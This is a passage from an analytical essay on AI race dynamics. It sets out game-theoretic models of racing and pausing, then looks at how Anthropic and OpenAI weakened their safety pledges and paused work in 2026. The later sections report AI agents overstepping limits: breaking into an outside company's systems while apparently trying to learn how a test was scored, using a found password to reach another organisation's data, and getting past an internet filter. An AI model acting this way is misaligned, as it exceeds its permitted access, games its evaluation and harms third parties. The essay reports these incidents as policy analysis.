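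With S at zero, a player with no rival would deploy only if πV > I + (1 − π)D. When the expected prize, πV, is above I but below this higher threshold, a player with a rival deploys to avoid coming second, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A larger disaster widens it, because D raises the higher threshold but not the lower one. Someone deciding for both players would count the loss twice and deploy only if πV > I + 2(1 − π)D.

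Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. A player that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival) from leading, which Tan calls the saviour premium. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. If D is 150 and a player puts its own risk of failure at 10% and its rival's at 12%, the premium is 3, and doubling D would double it. Tan says that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing in roughly this way.

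Tan places his model within the theory of irreversible investment, but he derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment. He leaves the best date to deploy, and therefore the exact value of waiting, for later work.

### An example with two developers

The following example uses invented numbers and is simpler than Tan's model. Two developers each choose whether to build a dangerous technology. Building costs 1. The prize V is worth 10, after allowing for the chance that a disaster spoils it, and if both build, each wins half the time. The probability of disaster is 10% whether one developer builds or both do. Each developer's expected payoff depends on how much it would lose in a disaster.

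| Choices | Loss of 50 | Loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds alone | 4 | −6 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 |
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Developer abstains, rival builds | −5 | −15 |

With a loss of 50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by building whatever the rival does, so both build and get −1, although they would each get 0 if both abstained.

If the loss is 150, a developer that expects its rival to abstain should abstain too, since building alone would bring −6. But if it expects the rival to build, it should still build, because −11 is better than −15. The game has become an assurance game. This change happens at a loss of 90, where the expected loss from building alone is 9, the same as the prize minus the cost.

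The cancelling argument therefore holds only if the rival is going to build. The developer then faces the same expected loss of 15 whether or not it builds, and building gains it half the prize for a cost of 1. If the rival is going to abstain, the argument fails because only the developer could cause a disaster.

In 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND found that two states can both hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the period before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already racing and nothing will deter it.

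Real developers are rarely certain what a rival will do. With a loss of 150, a developer in the example should build only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to build. That threshold rises to 84% with a loss of 300 and 97% with a loss of 1,500. So a bigger danger does discourage building, unless a developer is certain that its rival will build anyway.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons relies on the same assumption. He says that a more damaging nuclear war makes a first strike less attractive, while a more damaging AI disaster does nothing to delay deployment. But when S is zero, his thresholds for a first strike and a worthwhile deployment have the same formula, I + (1 − π)D. The cases differ because a state that doesn't strike expects peace, since its rival fears retaliation, while a developer that doesn't deploy expects its rival to deploy. AI developers would need some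 other reason to expect restraint, such as an agreement whose terms they can monitor.

Tan doubts that agreements to pause would work unless they changed the payoffs. He suggests that a regulator could require a large deposit, which a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. Only the leader would pay, so the penalty would not cancel out as a shared loss does. For the leader to choose what both players would choose together, the deposit would have to be 2D, which Tan admits is impossible if D is the loss from global ruin. Sharing the prize would also help. With a cost of 1 and an expected disaster loss of 5 for each player, the follower would need about 45% of the prize. Monitoring would calm the race while both sides were far from AGI, but could speed it up if one side saw that the other had nearly finished.

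He also expects little from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens people, because it would raise only their estimate of D. This seems too pessimistic, because a public disaster might also convince each side that the other had become afraid. In the example with a loss of 150, each developer would abstain once it thought the other less than 60% likely to build.

### When a pause serves each country's own interest

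In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the philosopher Edward Roussel and six co-authors argue, contrary to Tan, that a country acting purely in its own interest may choose a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

Their model has two countries, and each either pauses or races. The capability gap Δ measures how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard in things like computing power and research. Technological uncertainty σ measures how unpredictable the outcome is. If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

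1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries get −C. The chance of this is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing against a country that has paused multiplies the odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

From these payoffs, Roussel and colleagues work out how large C must be for a country to pause. Let p be the probability that the country would lose if both made the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, the country pauses when

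C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))p/0.15 − 1.

If its rival races, it pauses only when

C ≥ 0.85W(exp(B) − 1)p/0.15 − 1.

Their formulas give the following thresholds for C, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Country's position | W | σ | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
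| Ahead by 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two evenly matched countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 both race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize for winning or greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive.

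The result is different if one country is ahead by 0.2. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither has to trust the other because the frontrunner would pause anyway. A clear lead can therefore make a pause easier to reach, but only if the laggard fears losing control more than it wants to catch up.

Tan finds that no disaster is large enough to stop a player whose rival will deploy. In this model 8.9 is enough, because a country that pauses can still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe. When two countries are level and σ is 0.1, a country that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning, and its pause cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12%. But it is hard to see how a country that had really halted its work could beat one that hadn't. If it had no chance of winning, pausing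 wouldn't reduce the risk, and the second threshold would be infinite, as Tan says. The first threshold would remain, so the case for a moratorium between countries that trust each other is stronger than the case for stopping alone.

The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost, the first threshold for level countries would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

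Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, but they think governments increasingly see losing control as harmful. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, which called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, and the declaration that 28 countries signed that November at the first global summit on AI safety. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a country's decision depends on how C compares with the value of winning, and governments may have raised their estimates of both. Most of the official actions also date from 2023 and 2024, before the US government turned against AI regulation.

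They list several other simplifications. The countries choose only once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. Each country also acts as a single decision-maker, although an American president facing an election may care more about the next four years than about the country's long-term interest.

### When a second developer adds to the danger

The invented example assumed that two developers are no more dangerous than one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) examines what happens without this assumption. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, Conitzer heard some people call the decision to start this process a prisoner's dilemma, while others said the comparison was inaccurate.

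In his simplest game, starting the process brings a developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players. If both start it, each suffers expected damage of 2r. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between a half and 1. If r is below a half, both players gain even when both start. If r is above 1, starting harms a developer more than it helps, whatever its rival does, so both should hold back and neither needs to trust the other.

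The outcome changes if the second developer adds no danger. When r is 1.5, there is one equilibrium in which both players abstain and another in which both go ahead. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn the house down, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles may as well light some too. He thinks people would end up in this foolish equilibrium mainly through habit. The tenants may have lit tiny, harmless candles for years, so each expects the other to continue even when only large ones are for sale. AI companies may likewise expect each other to continue because earlier systems were less dangerous.

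Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these extremes, and the cancelling argument can fail even if a second developer adds only a little danger. In the earlier example with a loss of 150, a developer whose rival was building gained 4 by joining in. That gain disappears if joining raises the probability of disaster from 10% to more than about 12.7%. With a loss of 1,500, raising it to 10.3% is enough. The worse the disaster would be, the less danger a second developer has to add before it does better by abstaining.

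How much danger another company adds depends on what would cause the disaster. If every company uses the same fatally flawed method, the second company adds very little. If the danger comes from accidents or stolen models, each company adds nearly as much as the one before. Anyone who says "they will build it anyway" is therefore making a claim about the source of the danger as well as about the rival.

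Developers also gain more from restraint when they bear the risk of their own carelessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a repeated game in which a player's unsafe choices build up a private risk. In each round, both players earn 1 if both choose safe development and 2 if both choose unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Once the private risk can reach about 13%, two players who are always safe expect to earn more over the whole game than two who never are. But unsafe development still earns a player more in any single round, and the experiment found that falling behind pushes players towards it.

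### When developers disagree about the danger

In all these games, both sides see the same risk. But experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and that disagreement can cause trouble even among people who want only what is best for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N agents, any of whom can take an action that affects all of them. Each estimates the value of the action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, which follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, so that nobody should act, a single agent wrongly goes ahead with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one of N agents does so is

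1 − 0.84^N.

This is about 50% for four agents, 82% for ten and 97% for twenty. The group acts too often because the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting.

Joseph Rotblat, who later left Los Alamos, may have been in this position. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He expected other scientists were making the same discovery, and some of them may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he decided that the German threat justified telling colleagues, and so helped start Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to release a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which he did because he thought they could do little harm.

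Rivalry makes the problem worse. In the two-developer example with a loss of 150, building alone is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is below 6%. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 5% and the other at 10%. The optimist builds regardless of what its rival does. The pessimist would have abstained if its rival had, but now it does better to build too, so one developer's low estimate has turned an assurance game into a race.

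The model probably overstates the problem by assuming that the agents' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together. But the model probably also understates the problem, because people who think a technology is too dangerous often don't found companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar worry about letting only those able to act vote on whether to act, because people who judged the action harmful may never have acquired the means to do it.

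They suggest that agents share their evidence, although this won't always bring agreement. Agents can also allow for the fact that whoever is most eager to act has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, an agent that knows one other could act should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four agents the threshold is about 1. Or agents can defer to a vote or a law, as American biologists in effect did in 1974 when they stopped some genetic experiments until they could discuss the risks together. A national law doesn't fully solve the problem, because the country with the most optimistic view of a technology will probably have the weakest law.

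If a treaty takes effect only when every country ratifies it, the country that wants it least can block it for all the others.

Deferring to the group also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. But they concede that unilateral action may have done good overall in past centuries, when most scholars were too deferential to authority.

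### Whether a lead buys security

In the models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues, the case for racing depends on how much the winner gains. Many politicians assume that a country gains lasting security by getting ahead. In early 2025 President Trump described AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership, and Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". That May the US House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law.

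In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this way of thinking the Regulation Sacrifice. On this view, every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation seriously slows innovation, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer, and he disputes all three claims.

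He cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 on how long a lead lasts. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, the winner's advantage is smaller than politicians think. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that is neither ahead nor behind would pause alone at a danger of 8.9 when W is 1, but at 5.9 when W is 0.7. But a supporter of racing could use the AI Index figures to argue that even a short delay would lose the lead. A lead of a few months might also be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly, and past gaps between chatbots are weak evidence about that case.

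On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and one review found that such regulation usually has little effect on competitiveness. He credits emission standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But car makers can measure exhaust emissions, while AI developers don't have an equally clear test of whether a new system is safe.

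His argument about security is the most relevant to shared danger. He expects that removing safeguards would expose a country first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. If the technology spreads within months, a country that develops dangerous abilities without safeguards soon faces enemies with the same abilities.

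Abiri's evidence on cost mostly concerns rules that companies can follow while they keep working. It gives less support to the idea that a country or company could stop for a year without losing much, since a rival that closed most of a gap in thirteen months could overtake it during the pause.

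## What restraint costs an AI company, and how voluntary pledges have fared

What a company loses by waiting is easier to estimate than what a country loses, because a company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what could hurt its business. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By then, Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, had both changed their written safety promises and stopped some of their work after accidents.

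### Revenue, contracts and a lead of a few months

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports. Companies going public usually disclose a long list of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic expects such losses.

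By a rough calculation, delaying new models by six weeks could cost Anthropic about $2.7 billion in revenue in a quarter like the third of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. Suppose that new models caused all of this growth, that growth continued at the same rate, and that the delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks. Revenue at any later date would then be about 16% lower than without the delay. The real loss could be smaller, because customers also find new uses for models they already have. It could be larger if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there.

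Anthropic could survive such a loss easily. At the end of June it had over $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. But it also has contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, this would be about $90 billion a year, while the third quarter's revenue amounts to $67 billion a year. The company is relying on growth to close the gap. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of defaulting on its financing agreements.

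Ordinary shareholders have little power to make Anthropic hurry. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board. Shareholders can still sell their shares, but on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model, the price was up 8% at $99, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). One day's price is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have regarded the six-week delay as a serious loss.

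The delay may matter more for Anthropic's position in the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions. A company that is three months ahead would lose about half its lead in a six-week pause. In the public-information version of the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, the leader's precautions are proportional to its lead, so half the lead would support only half the precautions. A pause would have to make the company's models a good deal safer to be worth losing that much of its lead.

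Lost time may also be hard to make up. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic plans to have its AI build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. If each model speeds up work on the next, a company that starts one model six weeks late may fall more than six weeks behind on later ones.

Restraint also takes staff away from making models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Together they make up only about 2% or 3% of its 5,300 employees, but many of the first group came from the teams that train and run its models, and the second group includes senior technical leaders.

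Carelessness can also harm an AI company, as Anthropic told investors in the same prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. The same fear led American nuclear utilities to inspect one another after Three Mile Island. This risk gives each AI company a reason to prevent its own accidents, but its caution does not protect it from a competitor's.

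### How promises to pause became conditional

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained one of the clearest promises of voluntary restraint any AI company had made. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities could be and set safeguards for each level. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, but did not otherwise make the promise depend on what competitors did. Anthropic itself decided whether its safeguards were good enough, so outsiders could check little beyond what it published.

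The company then weakened the promise in stages. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk. This argument fails if the danger comes from separate accidents or thefts at each company. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, lists other commitments that Anthropic allegedly dropped without openly admitting it, including planning for pauses and defining the next danger level before training models at the current one.

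OpenAI added a similar condition to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce any adjustment publicly, which is the only one of these steps that outsiders could easily check.

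Anthropic removed its original promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that one company probably could not build the strictest safeguards by itself. Anthropic instead committed to publishing safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models, which give outsiders more information but are written by the company itself.

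Competition was therefore a stated reason for both changes, but the two conditions would work differently if every company adopted them. Under OpenAI's clause, each company could keep its safeguards as long as the others did, as in an assurance game, though one careless company could give the rest an excuse to lower theirs. Under Anthropic's, two evenly matched companies would not have to pause, however dangerous their AI systems became, because neither would have a lead. Judging by the models of racing, precautions are often most at risk when the race is close.

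### The accidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could hack into computers. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models for researchers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

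Anthropic had similar failures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), the company's prospectus describes four models that reached external computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The tests involved an outside partner, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system, and looked at somebody's personal data.

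These incidents prompted the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition within hours. The petition did not commit anybody to slowing down, so there was no promise to check. Most signatories did not want AI development to stop. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

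Both companies did stop some work that summer. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and interrupted its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

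Some people in the industry credited the petition for the pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, called them a possible success for it, but urged companies to act "proactively" next time. The accidents were probably a bigger cause. Each company had just discovered that it couldn't reliably contain its own models during tests, which would be a reason to stop even without a rival or a petition.

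The pauses don't seem to have kept either company out of the market for long. On 31 August, Anthropic described its pause, and the next day it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026). OpenAI began to release its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, two days later. Both models might have come out earlier without the pauses, but only the companies know what they had planned.

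OpenAI gave up more in the autumn. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter meant to block its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

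OpenAI was then holding back a finished product while its competitors were selling theirs. It still launched another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, with a focus on operating computers and a price 50% lower for developers. METR had studied the July attack independently, but the public knew about the pauses mainly from the companies' own statements.

### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. He said he had changed his mind over the preceding months because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

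He still thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had been mistaken. The models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and he compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, so he expected an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly. Bostrom makes a similar assumption when he recommends developing a capability quickly and then pausing to study it. Both arguments share a weakness in relying on developers to recognise the right moment to slow down.

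Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else, but made no such promise to slow down. Competition was an explicit part of the reasoning, since Amodei wanted a coordinated slowdown that would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

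Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said his company had already delayed one of its models over safety and security, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

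OpenAI had thus matched the part of the plan that restricts a company least. Evaluators may embarrass a company or slow it down a little, but it can admit them and still develop AI about as fast as before. Amodei and Altman both supported a slower pace in principle, but neither promised to slow down if the other didn't. Companies would behave this way if they were in an assurance game and did not yet trust each other, or if they wanted credit for caution and expected nobody to hold them to it.

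### A delay that only Anthropic could measure

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed laws for frontier AI and described what Anthropic was already doing on its own. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic needed the time to make its models behave more reliably and to protect their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards.

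Amodei said Anthropic delayed the model because the company had raised its standards for the next generation of models and did not yet meet them, not because of an accident. He promised a longer delay if its safety and security work still fell short in January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, published by Sambad English, reports that the company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards, and limited its own staff's use of one model while tests continued. Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

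These steps went further than many observers had expected. A month earlier, thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Amodei still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he had now delayed a model without asking any competitor to do the same.

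Commenters on LessWrong soon asked whether the delay was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the later stages of their training, in which case a gap before the next pretraining run would have been normal. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also paying for security and moving researchers to safety work, which would make little sense if the pause were fake.

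Anthropic had never published a schedule, so an outsider who learned in January that pretraining had begun would not know whether it had started six weeks late or on time. The delay also covered only the pretraining of one model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that it did not apply to all of the company's research and development. Anthropic could therefore use the spare computing power to improve existing models or serve more customers, which would make the delay less of a sacrifice than it sounds.

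The prospectus offers some support for Anthropic's account. In it, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. A company that knowingly misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued, so this statement is stronger evidence than an essay. But, as Radar Digital notes, Anthropic did not say which model it delayed or when. It may have been the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, or an earlier one. The evaluators Anthropic has since admitted are better placed to settle the question, if they can see its training schedule and are free to report what they find.

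Anthropic and its rivals kept releasing products. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra just before the month in which Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining. At about that time, Google was still evaluating its new Gemini model, Argon, and thezvi expected a further version of Astra. On 9 November, Anthropic announced new versions of two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Any commercial cost of the delay would therefore come mostly in 2027, when the next generation arrives later than it otherwise would have.

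### Competition, accidents and publicity

OpenAI and Anthropic said they weakened their promises partly because of competitors, and that they paused work because of accidents or weak security. If these explanations are true, competition did more to change what the companies promised than to prevent them from pausing in an emergency.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that Anthropic kept its principles only while they cost it little. The removal of the 2023 promise fits this argument. A promise to pause costs almost nothing until a company has a model it would have to hold back, and Anthropic withdrew the promise while its revenue was growing extremely fast. The delay of November 2026 fits less well, because Anthropic held back a model nine months after giving itself permission not to. Anthropic may still have been able to afford the delay, since it had recently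 raised a great deal of money and knew that OpenAI had lost time too. Anthropic's written policy was a poor guide to its behavior both times.

Changed beliefs are also part of the explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that a pause by one company would do little good. That is a belief about rivals, and Anthropic did not say that AI had turned out to be safer than it thought. By September Amodei had come to think that the danger was closer and that extra time would be more useful. Someone could reasonably hold all these views at once, and so refuse to promise a pause in advance, call for everyone to slow down, and still delay a model when the benefit seemed worth a six-week wait.

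But a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to believe that its own restraint would be useless. In Tan's model, a company that sincerely fears disaster but expects its rival to go ahead behaves much like one that only wants the prize, so outsiders can't tell the two apart by watching them race.

The sale of shares gave Anthropic another motive to talk about danger, because a company that warns of its technology's enormous power also advertises it to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later it published a report suggesting a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue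 at full speed.

This explanation fits the delay less well. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so an essay published eleven days later could not raise the price at which it had sold them. Anthropic had told investors about a delay in its prospectus, but presented it as a cost. Publicity aimed at politicians is a more plausible motive. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. One LessWrong commenter was suspicious because the six-week delay would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats. A company hoping to influence new laws would benefit from looking responsible then, whether or not its delay was sincere.

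### The race to the top

Amodei answers critics who expect competition to weaken safety by saying it can also strengthen it. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top. He also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to act on its principles.

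The mechanism is plausible for recruits, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and 1,100 employees at four of them signed a petition about the speed of development. In what is probably the best public example, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI promised the same, and within weeks the White House had persuaded several companies to sign a voluntary accord recommending similar steps. Amodei's other evidence is his own recollections, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

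Rivals have more reason to copy a practice when it attracts staff or customers and doesn't slow them down much. Using evaluators and publishing research fit that description. Delaying training doesn't, because a rival that copies the delay loses time it could use to catch up. By early December, no competitor had publicly matched Anthropic's six-week training delay. As RogerDearnaley pointed out, OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time in the autumn, but because of its own accidents.

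Amodei admits that the strategy speeds up the whole field, because a company has more influence over others when it is in the lead and so has to stay there. RogerDearnaley illustrated why such a company would not simply stop. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it first, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by stopping alone. This difference is the saviour premium from Tan's model, so it depends on Anthropic being right that it is the safest developer.

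The race to the top is worth running if it makes rivals safer by enough to outweigh the danger of a faster race. Nobody has measured either effect. With the same numbers, if Anthropic's example raised the rivals' figure from 60% to 70% but the extra speed then lowered both figures by 25 points, Anthropic would end up at 55% and the rivals at 45%. Everybody would be worse off than if Anthropic had stayed out and the rivals had remained at 60%.

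Anthropic's decision in January will test its restraint more than its decision in November did. Its rivals may have released stronger models by then, and the company will have to judge for itself whether its security is good enough. Extending the delay while losing ground to them would be better evidence of restraint than anything it has published. If it goes ahead on schedule, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it met its own standard or lowered it.

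## When self-interested rivals can sustain a pause

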